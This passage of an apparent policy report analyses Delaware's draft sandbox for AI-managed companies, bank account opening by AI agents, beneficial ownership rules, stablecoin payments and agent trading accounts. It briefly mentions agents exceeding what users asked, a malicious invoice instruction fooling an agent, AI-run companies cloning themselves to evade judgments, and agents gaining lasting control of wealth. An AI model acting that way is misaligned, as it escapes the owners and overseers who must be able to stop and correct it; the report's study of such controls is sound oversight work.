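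Each test must finish within 24 months, and the whole programme would close 30 months after it began. Zeberkiewicz's draft also lets the Secretary of State, or someone the Secretary appoints, immediately suspend a participant and order its AIC dissolved. This requires only reasonable grounds to believe that the participant is about to break the law or act outside the approved purpose. A participant can appeal only to the committee, which the Secretary chairs.

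That is much faster than a lawsuit, but it concentrates power in an official with a stake in the scheme. In July Patibanda-Sanchez promoted the AIC in an article written with John Nay, whose company Norm Ai leads the partnership developing the framework with industry. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, say the programme's end date will leave legislators "a full record" on which to decide what comes next. The dates in the draft don't guarantee this. The committee need not publish interim reports, and its final report is due up to six months after the last test ends. The act would expire 36 months after enactment, so if the programme started as late as the draft allows, the final report could be due after the law requiring it had lapsed.

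### A loss larger than the company's capital

Suppose an AIC has $300,000 in cash and no debts, and the required minimum is $100,000. Its agent breaks a contract, and the company now owes a supplier $1 million. It can pay $300,000, which leaves the supplier $700,000 short.

Under one section of the Delaware House of Representatives draft, the debt belongs to the company alone, and the member is not liable for it "by way of contribution or otherwise" solely because of being the member. But another section requires the member to add enough capital to keep the company adequately capitalised, and lets a creditor enforce that duty on the company's behalf. The company now needs assets of more than $1.1 million (the debt plus the minimum), so the member would have to add just over $800,000. The supplier could then collect in full, and the member would have covered the shortfall despite the protection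 from liability.

The member could answer that the duty is to *keep* a company capitalised, so it no longer applies once the company is closing, and that a member may dissolve an AIC at any time. The supplier could reply that the shield blocks only liability that comes solely from being a member, while the duty to add capital comes from a separate section. Letting the member escape by dissolving the company would also make that duty worthless just when a creditor needs it. The supplier has the better argument on the wording, but the shield's purpose favours the member, since Zeberkiewicz described it as the incentive for joining the sandbox. If Delaware wants the shield to protect members in this situation, it will probably have to rewrite one of the two sections.

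This conflict gives some support to the law professor Ann Lipton. Jenkins (2026) reports in *Alternative Entities* that she questioned whether an AIC would provide the protection its designers intend.

The supplier has other ways to seek payment from the member. Courts sometimes hold an owner liable when a company is a mere instrument of the owner or acted as the owner's agent. The draft blocks such claims if the AIC was adequately capitalised when the agent acted, so a loss that appears later does not allow them. The supplier could still argue that $300,000 was never enough for a business that could lose $1 million. The member is also liable for using the AIC to commit fraud or wilfully break the law, and for allowing business that the member should have known was outside the company's stated purpose.

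All of this helps only if the member has money. An applicant must prove it is adequately capitalised when it applies, but a member that is itself an LLC could have almost no assets two years later. The draft permits insurance but does not require it. The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* says the AIC is arguably an entirely new challenge for the insurers that cover claims against directors and officers.

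### If the member dies or goes bankrupt

Under the draft, a person who dies or becomes bankrupt automatically stops being the member, and an AIC without a member dissolves. The operating agreement cannot change that. Bayern designed his companies to survive their founder's exit, but an AIC that lost its member would have to pay its debts and close even if its business was thriving.

Inside the sandbox, the AIC's member is always an organisation, so a human's death would matter only indirectly. If the sole owner of the member LLC dies, the AIC keeps its member as long as that LLC survives, and Delaware's LLC law by default gives the dead owner's representative 90 days to continue it. Bankruptcy of the member LLC, however, would dissolve the AIC. A bankruptcy trustee might contest this, because federal law restricts rules that take a debtor's property merely for going bankrupt.

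The rule on death would matter more if Delaware later made AICs permanent and open to individuals, as the company chapter of the draft already allows. The dead member's representative may wind up the company but does not have to. A court can appoint a receiver, but someone would first have to notice the death. The AIC and its member must report changes in contact details within five days to the company's registered agent, the local firm that receives its legal papers. Once the member had died, only the software would be left to report the death, which dissolves the company. A dissolved AIC may keep trading for a reasonable time to preserve the value of its assets.

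### Could the member be an LLC with no human behind it?

Based on its wording alone, the draft might allow an LLC controlled by software to become the member of an AIC managed by the same software. A member may be a Delaware LLC, and the draft does not require that LLC to have a human owner.

The draft does require human contacts. The application must name an individual who will deal with the committee. The registered agent must hold the name, address and telephone number of a "member representative", defined as an individual the member has chosen to act for it. By accepting the role, the representative agrees to answer to Delaware's courts in cases about the company. The registered agent must also follow any state rules on verifying its contacts' identities, keep an office in Delaware with a human manager generally present, and serve more than 50 companies that are not AICs.

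None of these people has to own or control anything. A lawyer or a paid nominee could fill the role, and the draft does not make the representative liable for the company's debts. A court could question the representative, but that person might know only that the instructions came by email.

The committee could ask who owns the applicant and refuse admission if nobody does. It seems likely to ask, given the attention its first cases would attract. Changes after admission are harder to control. The draft regulates any transfer of the AIC from one member to another, and requires a new public filing, but it has no similar rule for changes in who owns the member. A founder could win the committee's approval as the human owner of an LLC and then withdraw from the LLC, and the AIC's certificate would still be accurate. The committee could close this gap by requiring members to report changes in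 their own ownership.

An AIC that applied for a tax number would still need a human responsible party under IRS rules, which are stricter than the draft's.

### What a ban on personhood stops

Idaho was the first state to ban AI personhood, in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and later Tennessee. Idaho's law denies personhood to AI, environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. Campaigns for the rights of rivers and animals shaped this list as much as fears about AI did. North Dakota excluded AI from the state's general definition of a "person". Utah forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI.

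State bans on AI personhood prevent software from holding rights in its own name. In Idaho, for example, an AI agent cannot own a warehouse or sue a supplier. No one can sue the agent either, so its owner cannot shift liability to a defendant with no money.

An LLC can own property and enter leases no matter who or what makes its decisions, so Bayern's argument doesn't rely on treating software as a person. If an LLC owns a warehouse and its human members let an AI agent choose the tenants, the leases bind the LLC.

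Many states follow a model LLC statute that defines a manager as a "person". Where that definition applies, a ban on AI personhood would probably also prevent a company from naming an AI system as its manager. The company could still have a human manager who approves whatever the system proposes, or an operating agreement that commits the company to following the system's output.

Ohio's House Bill 469 would declare AI systems nonsentient, deny them personhood, bar them from owning property, and void any appointment of an AI system as a company's officer, director or manager. It would also make the owner or user of an AI system responsible for harm the system causes. If Manfred holds an office in Aineko LLC, the bill would remove it from that office. The company would still exist, and a human could take over as manager without changing anything else.

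| | Can software own property or sue? | Can it hold the office of manager? | Can it make the decisions in practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personhood bans | No | Probably not, where a manager must be a "person" | Yes |
| Ohio House Bill 469 | No | No, the appointment is void | Yes, if a human holds the office and follows its advice |
| Delaware's draft | No, the company owns and the member sues | Yes, after the committee approves | Yes, with a signed record of every action |

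As the table shows, the Delaware draft and the personhood bans are compatible. The draft treats the agent as a "person" only in its role as manager. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC could sue at the agent's direction, but under the draft only the member, not the agent, can start a lawsuit to enforce the company's rights.

The Ohio bill would conflict with the Delaware draft, which requires an AIC's manager to be an AI agent. Under the internal affairs doctrine, an AIC might still operate in Ohio unless a court read the ban as covering companies formed in other states. Voiding a manager's appointment could also harm people who do business with the company. A company that regretted a contract with a supplier could argue that its manager never had authority to sign it. The supplier would then have to rely on the older rule that a company is bound when it has led others to believe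 that someone has authority to act for it.

### Whether legal form makes agents easier to hold to account

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that autonomous commerce is coming whether or not the law provides for it. They say that giving an agent a company makes its conduct traceable and creates "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". They think a ban would drive the activity offshore and onto anonymous systems that no court can reach. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the Delaware committee that produced the draft, complained at a June meeting that agents already trade and no one is clearly responsible when something goes wrong.

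Jenkins, who writes about corporate law, asks why anyone would want a legal entity designed to protect the owners of Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that the liability shield seemed too generous and lacked a developed justification, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). On 26 October James Comer, the Republican chair of the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents on safety assessments and the industry's involvement. A press release carried by Targeted News Service announced an investigation into the plan's "Potential for Harm" and "Lack of Transparency". Comer warned that the plan could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI, and the governor's office said it was reviewing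 his letter.

Much of this disagreement is about what an AIC would replace. Anyone harmed by an AI agent would clearly be better off if it were run by an AIC, with a named member and cash in the bank, than if it were anonymous and had only a cryptocurrency wallet. They would be worse off with an AIC than with a human who runs the agent in his own name and is personally liable for the harm it causes. The most common alternative is probably an ordinary LLC, which already limits its owners' liability and has no minimum capital or duty to log what its software does. Compared with an LLC, the AIC looks strict, except for its extra protection against claims that the company was merely the member's agent or instrument.

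Founders who dislike the AIC's strict conditions can use the ordinary LLC, so the AIC would mostly attract firms that were willing to behave well under supervision. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue against prohibition on the grounds that companies could go elsewhere, but the same objection applies to their committee. Delaware could require any company managed by an AI agent to become an AIC. The draft does not do this, and the rule would be hard to enforce against a company whose human manager follows the software's advice.

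Arbel, Goldstein and Salib make a more ambitious case in *How to Count AIs*. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. It is meant to solve both the "thin" problem of finding a responsible human and the "thick" problem of identifying which AI system did something when systems can copy themselves, split up and merge. An A-corp would own money and computing power that its agents need for their goals, so the agents controlling it would have reason to keep out any agent that might waste its assets or get it sued. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect that each A-corp would eventually act as a stable unit that fines and lawsuits can deter.

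Copying is also the main threat to this idea. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) reports two researchers' warning that AI-run companies could hold corporate rights while escaping accountability by cloning themselves. A judgment against one company does little to deter software that already runs another. Arbel and his co-authors can answer that a company's assets are not copied along with the software, so abandoning the company means losing them. That answer works for a company with a warehouse and a large bank balance, but poorly for one whose main asset is the software. Delaware's draft would slow the copying of AICs, since each new test needs its own application, but an agent could move to an ordinary LLC without asking the committee.

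The A-corp is supposed to make an agent behave by giving it wealth to lose, so the agent must have a fairly secure hold on that wealth. This worries people who fear that agents will gain lasting power. Delaware's draft gives the agent very little hold on wealth, because the company's member takes the profits, can alter the agent's abilities and can dissolve the company at any time. Fines would therefore mostly deter the member. Delaware's draft is safer than the A-corp for limiting what software can keep, provided that a human controls the member.

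## Opening a business bank account through a chatbot

A company usually needs a bank account to receive payments, and American banks must by law find out which humans own and run any company that applies for one. In April 2026 Meow, which also forms LLCs through Claude, began letting customers open and operate business accounts through AI agents. Two federally insured banks, Cross River Bank and Grasshopper Bank, provide the accounts and are responsible for checking customers, since Meow itself is not a bank.

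### Who does each step

*Business Banking Account for an LLC*, by Meow's chief executive, Arvanaghi (2026), describes the process most fully. The user gives an agent access to a business email inbox. The agent signs up with that address, then reads and enters the passcode Meow sends there. It fills in the application from the company's documents, including the letter confirming the company's tax number, the state registration certificate and the operating agreement. It also lists each beneficial owner's name, role and ownership share.

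Next, Meow requires the owner, rather than the agent, to complete an identity check. The agent sends the owner a link to Plaid, an outside company that runs the check. The owner enters a Social Security number, photographs a driving licence and takes a selfie, which takes about five minutes. Plaid reports the result to Meow, and the AI model never receives the documents or photographs.

The partner bank then reviews the file. Accounts that agents open get the same review as any others, according to Meow's *How do I open a bank account using an AI agent* (2026). Meow says an unusual ownership structure, or an earlier problem in sanctions or money-laundering checks, can lead to a closer review.

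| Step | Who performs it |
|---|---|
| Sign up and confirm the email address | The agent, using an inbox the user has opened to it |
| Fill in the application | The agent |
| Prove the owner's identity | The human owner, through Plaid |
| Review the file and approve the account | The partner bank |
| Turn on wires, transfers and cards | The account holder |
| Approve each payment | The account holder, unless they choose full autonomy |

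At first the agent can look at the account and prepare payments, but the customer must approve each payment before any money goes out. Arvanaghi writes that Meow's system enforces this limit through the agent's access key, so a malicious instruction hidden in an invoice might fool the agent but could not release the money.

Customers can turn off the requirement to approve payments. Arvanaghi describes an optional setting, full autonomy, under which the agent pays without asking, although Meow promised in its launch post, *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account* (Crawford, 2026), that "No approval means no movement." Someone who chooses full autonomy could take a selfie once and never look at the account again.

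The customer can also revoke the agent's key, which cuts off its access at once and leaves the account open. This meets much of the standard for revocation in *Delegation Rights*, but it only works if the customer can get into the account. Arvanaghi says the agent controls the email address used to verify the account. If that address is also used to recover a lost login, the agent may be able to regain access more easily than the customer.

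The posts are marketing. They describe what Meow offers but give little evidence of how well it works, because they don't report how many applications the partner banks refuse, how often a false identity gets through or how many customers choose full autonomy. The one account by a user is in Archetype's *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts* (2026). Archetype is an investor in Meow and had reason to play up the agent's independence, but it reported that the agent worked alone only until it reached the verification documents, which a human had to sign off.

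### The headlines

In Meow's process, a person uses a phone to photograph their own face for the know-your-customer check, though AI Productivity's *AI Agents Can Now Open Business Bank Accounts Without Human Help* said agents could pass it "without a human touching the keyboard". Miami Herald's *AI agents can now open bank accounts and move your money* said banks had always wanted a human to sign, and described this as a lock that "just came off".

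Meow's wording probably encouraged the mistake. Crawford listed "complete KYC" among the jobs a customer could do through an AI model, which is true in the sense that the agent starts the check and waits for the result. EMARKETER's *AI agents could make opening—and switching—bank accounts easier* repeated the claim but more accurately described the product as an AI layer on top of business banking. Archetype said more directly that "the agent isn't the legal account holder."

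An AI agent can now do the clerical work of opening a business bank account, which saves a founder perhaps an afternoon. The agent can also keep operating the account afterwards, which matters more to anyone worried about AI systems gaining lasting power.

### What the bank has to find out

Two federal rules apply. The older one, *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, appears in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. It requires a bank to be able to form "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer". When the customer is a company, the bank collects its name, its physical address, and either its tax number or confirmation that it has applied for one. A registration certificate can prove that the company exists.

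A bank can complete this check without looking at any human, unless it cannot verify the company in other ways and has to look into the people with authority over the account. It also does not have to identify whoever fills in the form. Under FinCEN's *Interagency Interpretive Guidance on Customer Identification Program Requirements*, when someone opens an account for a competent adult using a power of attorney, that person is only an agent and the bank's customer is the named owner. The guidance is about twenty years old and concerns human agents, but the same reasoning fits software that applies on behalf of an LLC.

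This left a large gap, since a company could hold an account at a bank that had no idea who owned it. FinCEN's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016) closed much of the gap, after the agency found that criminals and kleptocrats could use such accounts anonymously. Since May 2018 banks have had to identify a company's beneficial owners and verify their identities. eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers* gives two tests:

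- **Ownership:** every individual who directly or indirectly owns 25% or more of the company.
- **Control:** one individual with significant responsibility to control, manage or direct it, such as a chief executive or managing member.

At most four people can each own at least a quarter of a company, so a bank ends up with between one and five names. Indirect holdings count. FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) gives an example in which companies A and B each own half of the customer. Betty owns 40% of A and a third of B, which gives her 20% plus 16⅔% of the customer, or 36⅔%, so the bank must identify her. Carl's only holding is a third of B, which gives him 16⅔% of the customer, so the bank doesn't have to identify him.

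The ownership test may produce no names. Five friends with 20% each all fall below the threshold, as would every human connected with Bayern's two LLCs that own each other. Even then, the control test requires the company to name one individual, which makes it the main obstacle in American banking law to a company with no human in it.

### When software exercises the control

A company cannot name an AI agent under the control test because an agent is not an individual. If an LLC's human manager leaves every decision to an agent but can overrule it or switch it off, the company can honestly name that manager. FinCEN expects a senior official who is responsible for how the organisation is run and has access to information about its daily operations, and a person can have that responsibility while delegating nearly all the work.

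If the operating agreement binds the company to the agent's decisions and gives the manager no power to change them, the manager looks very much like a nominee. FinCEN says companies may not name nominees as beneficial owners. If the company has no human manager or officer, nobody can fill in the form truthfully, and the bank cannot complete the check.

FinCEN has dealt with a similar problem in investment funds, which are often managed by another company. The bank then has to identify an individual responsible for controlling that company. Under the same approach, a bank dealing with an AI agent would identify whoever can alter or stop it. This would work for Delaware's proposed AIC, whose owner could end the agent's work at any time.

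The bank must verify that the person the company names is real, and a photocopy of a driving licence may be enough. But it may rely on the company's word that this person controls the company, unless it knows of facts that would reasonably cast doubt on that claim. FinCEN states that the bank need not investigate the ownership structure independently.

When a bank collects the owners' details, the person opening the account must certify that they are correct to the best of that person's knowledge. The drafters plainly imagined a human applicant. In Meow's process the agent submits the details, and neither Arvanaghi's guide nor the walkthrough describes a separate certification, although the owner may give one while accepting the terms. A bank would be wise to require one, since it is hard to hold anyone responsible for a false statement that only software made.

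Banks may also ask for more than the rule demands. Meow requires every applicant to upload an operating agreement, the document that would contain a clause binding the company to a program. A reviewer who read that clause would have good reason to doubt that the named manager was in control. Arvanaghi also warns that when one LLC owns another, the bank will trace ownership up to natural persons. If two LLCs owned each other, the reviewer would never reach a person and would presumably start asking questions.

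### Five accounts, one check

On 13 February 2026, FinCEN's *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026) relaxed the 2016 rule so that a bank no longer has to identify and verify a company's owners every time the company opens an account. The bank must still do so when the company opens its first account there, when the bank learns facts that cast doubt on its earlier information, and when the bank's risk procedures call for it.

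Suppose Ana owns and manages a small LLC that opens one account a month at the same bank from January to May. Under the original rule, the bank would have checked Ana five times. Davis Polk's *FinCEN streamlines CDD requirements, reducing compliance burden for covered financial institutions* explains that since 2018 banks could instead make one full check and then, at each later account, ask the company to confirm that the information was still correct. Under the new order, the bank checks Ana in January and may ask nothing about ownership in the next four months.

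The difference matters if Ana sells the company to Ben at the end of February. Before the order, the bank would have asked about the owners in March, and the company would have had to name Ben or lie. Now the company can open the March account while the bank still has Ana on file as the owner.

| Case | Original 2016 rule | With the 2018 option | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five accounts at one bank, same owner | 5 checks | 1 check, 4 confirmations | 1 check |
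| The same, but Ben buys the company after the second account | 5 checks, the third finding Ben | 2 checks, 3 confirmations | 1 check, unless something prompts another |
| One account at each of five banks | 5 checks | 5 checks | 5 checks |
| Five new companies, one account each at one bank | 5 checks | 5 checks | 5 checks |

If Ana had kept the company but handed all its decisions to an AI agent in February, the older rule might not have helped either. She would still have been the managing member in March and could have honestly confirmed it. But the order removes an occasion on which someone might have mentioned the change.

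The last row of the table is relevant to a setup Meow advertises, in which each agent can run its own LLC and each LLC can have its own account (Arvanaghi 2026, *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company*). Every new LLC is a new customer, so the bank still has to establish who owns and controls it. But if the owner already has a personal account at the bank, FinCEN's guidance lets the bank reuse the earlier identification as long as the company's representative confirms, even orally, that it is accurate. The owner might therefore not need to take another selfie when opening an account for a second company.

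Banks had long complained about repeating the same questions to customers who opened several accounts in a day. FinCEN conceded that the repeat checks "may generate useful information" but decided that they no longer fitted its risk-based approach. That reasoning seems fair for accounts opened on the same day, but weaker for accounts opened over five years, because the company's ownership may change in that time. The order is optional for banks, and FinCEN can revoke it.

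### Monitoring and closing an account

Despite the order, the bank must still understand what the customer wants the account for, watch for suspicious transactions and report them, update its information when the risk justifies it, and comply with sanctions. DLA Piper's *FinCEN issues exceptive relief from beneficial ownership identification and verification requirements* (2026) warns that sanctions law applies regardless of fault and covers any company at least half owned by sanctioned persons. A bank that loses track of its customers' owners could break that law without knowing it.

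Banks have no duty to ask about ownership on a fixed schedule or during a routine review. After a company opens its first account, the bank will mostly learn of a change in ownership when a payment looks odd or somebody reports it. Monitoring is good at catching a consultancy that suddenly sends large sums abroad. It is much less likely to reveal that software has taken over a company's decisions, because an agent that pays the usual suppliers and invoices the usual clients leaves the same record as a human bookkeeper.

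A bank needs procedures for customers it cannot identify, including when to refuse or close an account and when to file a suspicious activity report. These procedures matter because the identification rule lets a bank finish verifying a customer within a reasonable time after the account opens, under whatever restrictions the bank sets until then. Meow's process is stricter, since the agent gets its key only after the identity check clears.

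Closing an account stops the company from paying through it, but the company still exists and can apply to another bank. That bank may never learn why the first one closed the account. Meena Athinathan, who leads the banking practice at the consulting firm Cognizant, complained at a conference in June that rules limit how freely banks can share signs of fraud with each other, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*.

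### Agents that use a customer's password

Meow gives each agent its own key, so Meow can tell the agent's actions from the owner's. Many people instead give their agent the password to an ordinary account, and to the bank this looks like the customer logging in. Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at the US bank Truist, told the same conference that he had built working agents in about ten minutes. He doubted that his own bank's systems would distinguish the agents' activity from his.

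By October several of the largest banks had decided to keep AI agents out of customers' accounts. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that his bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them (Hong, 2026, *'You don't want rogue agents'*). Radar Digital's *U.S. banks block AI agents in customer accounts* reports that Morgan Stanley, Bank of America and Citi were imposing restrictions too. Axios reported that some agents had gone beyond what their users asked for, but Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money*.

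JPMorgan's measures apply to some of the services through which customers share their passwords, and a bank can identify traffic from a known service. An agent running on the customer's own computer, like the ones Ward built, would be much harder to recognise and therefore to block. The measures are therefore probably most effective against well-known commercial products and least effective against software that someone has set up to pass as a human.

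The best-known figures on this come from a survey of 500 fraud, risk and security leaders in the US and Britain by Darwinium, which sells AI fraud prevention and so benefits when banks feel unprepared. American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound* reports that 52% of the banks could not tell legitimate agents from malicious ones, compared with an average of about 40% across industries. Among all respondents, 48% let agents in by default and checked for problems afterwards, while 31% blocked agents unless explicitly allowed.

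Only 40% of the sample, about 200 people, worked at banks or financial technology firms, so the banks' figure comes from fewer people than that. If 100 of them were bankers, chance alone could move the 52% by about ten percentage points either way. The finding still agrees with what Ward, who had no product to sell, said about his own bank.

The biggest banks, including JPMorgan, restrict agents, but some smaller ones are giving them access to accounts (Yang, *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts*). In September, the payments company Ant International launched a business account that agents can use within set permissions (PYMNTS, *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts*, 2026). The brokerage Robinhood offers agents a separate account with spending limits and an off switch, and makes the user accept all the risk of the agent's orders. These arrangements are safer than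 sharing a password because the provider knows that software is acting and can shut it off without locking out the customer.

A company refused by one large bank can apply to a smaller one, so a single refusal is not a chokepoint. The rules on identifying owners come closer, because they apply to every federally regulated bank, large or small.

### A real person, and who gives the orders

How much protection those rules give depends on whether the software has human help. An agent with no sponsor has no face, licence or Social Security number, and Meow's process stops until a human supplies them, so the agent would have to use a stolen or invented identity. Criminals already try this, and 57% of the banks in Darwinium's survey had met deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of real people) more than once in the past year. That figure doesn't show how many attempts succeeded. The check is a real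 barrier to software acting alone, but its strength depends on how well Plaid can recognise fakes.

A check that a human must pass is hardly a barrier to an agent with a willing human, who can pass it, turn on full autonomy and walk away. Technical tools for recognising agents would not solve this either. Athinathan wants banks to run "know-your-agent" checks, which would confirm the human, the agent, the agent's permission and the customer's actual intention. However, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can show that someone authorised an agent but not who is legally responsible for it.

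The tax form and the identity check both give investigators someone to question afterwards, but only the identity check verifies who that person is. That is a good reason to keep the check, although it does not limit what the software can do with the account before anyone investigates.

Banks could learn more about who controls an account without a new law. Meow knows which customers have chosen full autonomy, and its partner banks could ask for that information and monitor those accounts more closely. They could also require every applicant who uses an agent to name a person who can stop it, and have that person stop it once before the account is activated.

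## Stablecoin wallets, cards and trading accounts for AI agents

An AI agent can spend money without being a bank's customer. It can hold stablecoins in a wallet that nobody has to approve. Stablecoins are digital tokens meant to keep the value of a currency, usually the US dollar. A human customer can also let the agent use a card or a trading account, within limits.

### What a key controls

A crypto wallet starts with a private key, a string of characters that works like a password. Software derives a public address from the key, which serves as an account number. The program behind a stablecoin records how many tokens belong to each address, as FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026) explains. To move tokens, the holder signs an instruction with the private key. Only someone with the key can produce this signature, which anyone can check against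 the address.

An agent can generate a key in less than a second, and no institution can refuse the agent a key or cancel it later. If two parties have copies, either can empty the wallet, and the ledger won't show which one did. Manfred's control of its wallet therefore depends on whether anyone at ClawBank also has the key.

Many agents do not fully control their wallets. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes commercial platforms that keep the keys for their customers' agents and top up the wallets from a central fund. Such a platform can refuse to sign a payment. An agent that keeps its own key on a rented server does not need a platform to sign, but whoever controls the server may be able to copy or delete the key.

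### One payment under x402

x402 is the most widely used protocol with which a program pays a website in stablecoins. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, and Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, developed it, and it launched in May 2025. The name comes from "402 Payment Required", a code that the web's engineers set aside in the 1990s and that websites hardly ever used.

Suppose an agent wants a piece of market data that costs one cent. Cloudflare's *x402* gives the steps:

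1. The agent requests the data from the seller's server.
2. The server replies with code 402, the price, the token it accepts, the blockchain to use and the seller's address.
3. The agent signs a payment authorisation and repeats the request with the authorisation attached.
4. The server, or an outside service called a facilitator, checks the authorisation and submits the transfer to the blockchain.
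5. The server sends the data and a confirmation.

The documentation for Avalanche, one of the blockchains that support x402, includes a sample payment authorisation. It lists the payer's and seller's addresses but has no field for anyone's name. The amount is 10,000 units of the stablecoin USDC, which is one cent because USDC divides each dollar into a million units. The authorisation is valid for 65 seconds and includes a one-time number so that nobody can use it twice.

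The facilitator usually pays the blockchain's fee but never holds the money. It could decline to pass on a payment, but the seller can use another facilitator or submit the transfer itself, so one facilitator's refusal doesn't block the payment. Once the transfer has gone through, no bank can reverse it, and the agent gets its cent back only if the seller returns it.

### How much of the traffic is real

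Ling and colleagues counted 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million, on the Base blockchain between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026. The number of payments is easy to inflate because facilitators cover the fees. An operator can pay itself millions of times for almost nothing, and doing so raises its service's place in public rankings. In November 2025, three wallets made about 27 million payments, almost all to themselves, and then stopped within two seconds of each other.

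Ling and colleagues traced where the money went to find out how much of the activity was real. About 21% of the payments, carrying 54% of the value, went from a wallet to itself or around a closed group of wallets. Another 64% of the payments stayed inside clusters of linked wallets, which might be fakery or one firm's internal bookkeeping. This leaves at most $20.3 million that isn't provably artificial. Only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service listed in the main x402 catalogue from a payer with no visible link to it. The true figure for independent commerce lies between these amounts, and blockchain data alone can't narrow the range.

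Traffic fell sharply in 2026, to 25.3 million payments between January and late June. The fall began on the day the largest facilitator started charging for each payment, although some of the biggest operators were winding down at about the same time. Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, cites data from the analytics company Artemis showing that the artificial share dropped from around 90% early on to the 20% range about 250 days after launch. This is compatible with Ling and colleagues' finding, because their totals include the inflated months of late 2025. But they also found that a small set of payers made nearly all the payments in every quarter.

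Even when a payment is real commerce, its record doesn't show whether an AI agent or an ordinary script made it. Hodge (2026) tried to tell the two apart in *Who's Actually Paying?*, written for TRM Labs, a company that sells blockchain analysis. He started with $52.7 million of x402 payments made on three blockchains since May 2025 and screened out about half as unlikely to be commerce. Of the remaining $25.6 million, roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million (0.6% to 7.5%) looked like payments by agents. Together, the agents he identified moved about $5,000 to $11,000 a month in 2026.

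Hodge's test counts a payer as an agent only if it pays varying amounts, so it misses an agent that buys the same thing repeatedly. Even if the monthly figure is ten times too low, the true amount would not rent much of a data centre. One reason spending is so low is that there is little to buy. The catalogue had 25,163 offers on Base, but these led to only 811 recipients, of whom 249 had ever received at least $10.

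None of this limits how much a wallet can hold. An agent with a million dollars in USDC could send it all in one ordinary transfer without x402, and that transfer would not appear in either study's count.

### Borrowing a customer's card

A card payment starts with a human or company that a bank has already identified. In June 2026 Visa arranged for agents inside OpenAI's models to pay through Visa Intelligent Commerce, according to American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* The agent pays with a token that substitutes for the card number. Mastercard's Agent Pay lets approved agents make card purchases, and its newer Agent Pay for Machines is for software that buys from other software. For example, an agent could buy a web domain and hosting for a small business within a budget.

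When an AI agent pays by card, the bank knows who the cardholder is but can less easily prove what they agreed to. Someone who asks for a cheap flight to Boston may not have agreed to a non-refundable one at five in the morning. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) tries to give merchants and payment firms a way to verify that the user authorised the agent's purchase.

Nobody has settled who pays when an AI agent makes a mistake. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* lists the user, the platform that ran the agent, the company that built the model and the merchant as candidates, and notes that clear legal precedents may not exist yet. Card networks let customers dispute a charge and recover the money from the merchant, but the deadlines and rules of evidence are designed for a human who placed one identifiable order, while an agent may place thousands in an hour.

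American law caps a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised charges at $50. The cap should still apply if a thief steals the agent's token, but probably not if the customer's own agent buys the wrong thing, because the customer authorised it to buy. The customer seems likely to bear most of the losses from such mistakes unless a bank or merchant volunteers to absorb them.

### Robinhood's separate accounts

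Since 27 May 2026, Robinhood customers have been able to connect an outside AI agent to a dedicated trading account. Robinhood's terms put all the risk of the agent's trading orders on the customer. Robinhood (2026) says the agent can trade only with the money the customer puts in that account. The customer is notified of every trade and can disconnect the agent with one tap. For shopping, the agent gets its own virtual credit card, with a spending limit that only the customer can change. The customer chooses whether to approve each purchase and can delete the card at any time.

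If a trade or payment looks wrong, Robinhood's support staff can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did. This provides a better record of consent than a card number does. But Robinhood says it does not supervise, monitor or audit the agents. It also warns that AI-driven trading may be hard to stop in real time, which could make an off switch less useful.

| | Wallet with the agent's own key | Card schemes | Robinhood trading account |
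|---|---|---|---|
| Human on record | None required | The cardholder | The customer |
| Record of consent | A signature from the key | Varies; AP2 is meant to prove authorisation | The customer's request and the agent's actions |
| Who can stop the agent | Another holder of the key, or the token's issuer | The cardholder or the bank | The customer or Robinhood |
| Who bears a loss from its mistake | The owner of the tokens | Unsettled | The customer |

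The Information reported that customers had opened more than 70,000 of these trading accounts by early July, out of a customer base of 27.7 million. Finder, a personal finance site, gives a later figure of about 200,000 customers and more than $1.6 billion in trades. Trading volume counts the same dollar every time an agent sells one share and buys another, so it overstates the money involved. Still, the gap between $1.6 billion and the $11,000 a month in Hodge's estimate suggests that agents mostly handle large sums when a human has lent them the money.

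Finder also reports that the agents can now trade cryptocurrency but cannot transfer it. The transfer ban matters more than the spending limit for preventing an agent from gaining lasting power, because an agent that could send coins to its own wallet would keep them after the customer pressed the off switch.

### The issuer's power to freeze

A private key prevents strangers from spending the tokens, but most stablecoins have a central issuer that can block transfers from a given address without the key. The GENIUS Act, the US stablecoin law of 2025, requires permitted issuers to have the technical ability to carry out lawful orders to freeze, seize or destroy tokens. In June 2025 the US government went to court to take USDT (Tether's stablecoin) that it linked to investment fraud. The amount, more than $225 million, was over four times the total of all the x402 payments Hodge counted.

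For agents, the power to freeze funds is unusually concentrated. Hodge found that 99.6% of x402 payments by value were in USDC, which a single company, Circle, issues. An agent could hold bitcoin, which has no issuer to freeze it, but nearly every seller in the x402 catalogue asks for USDC.
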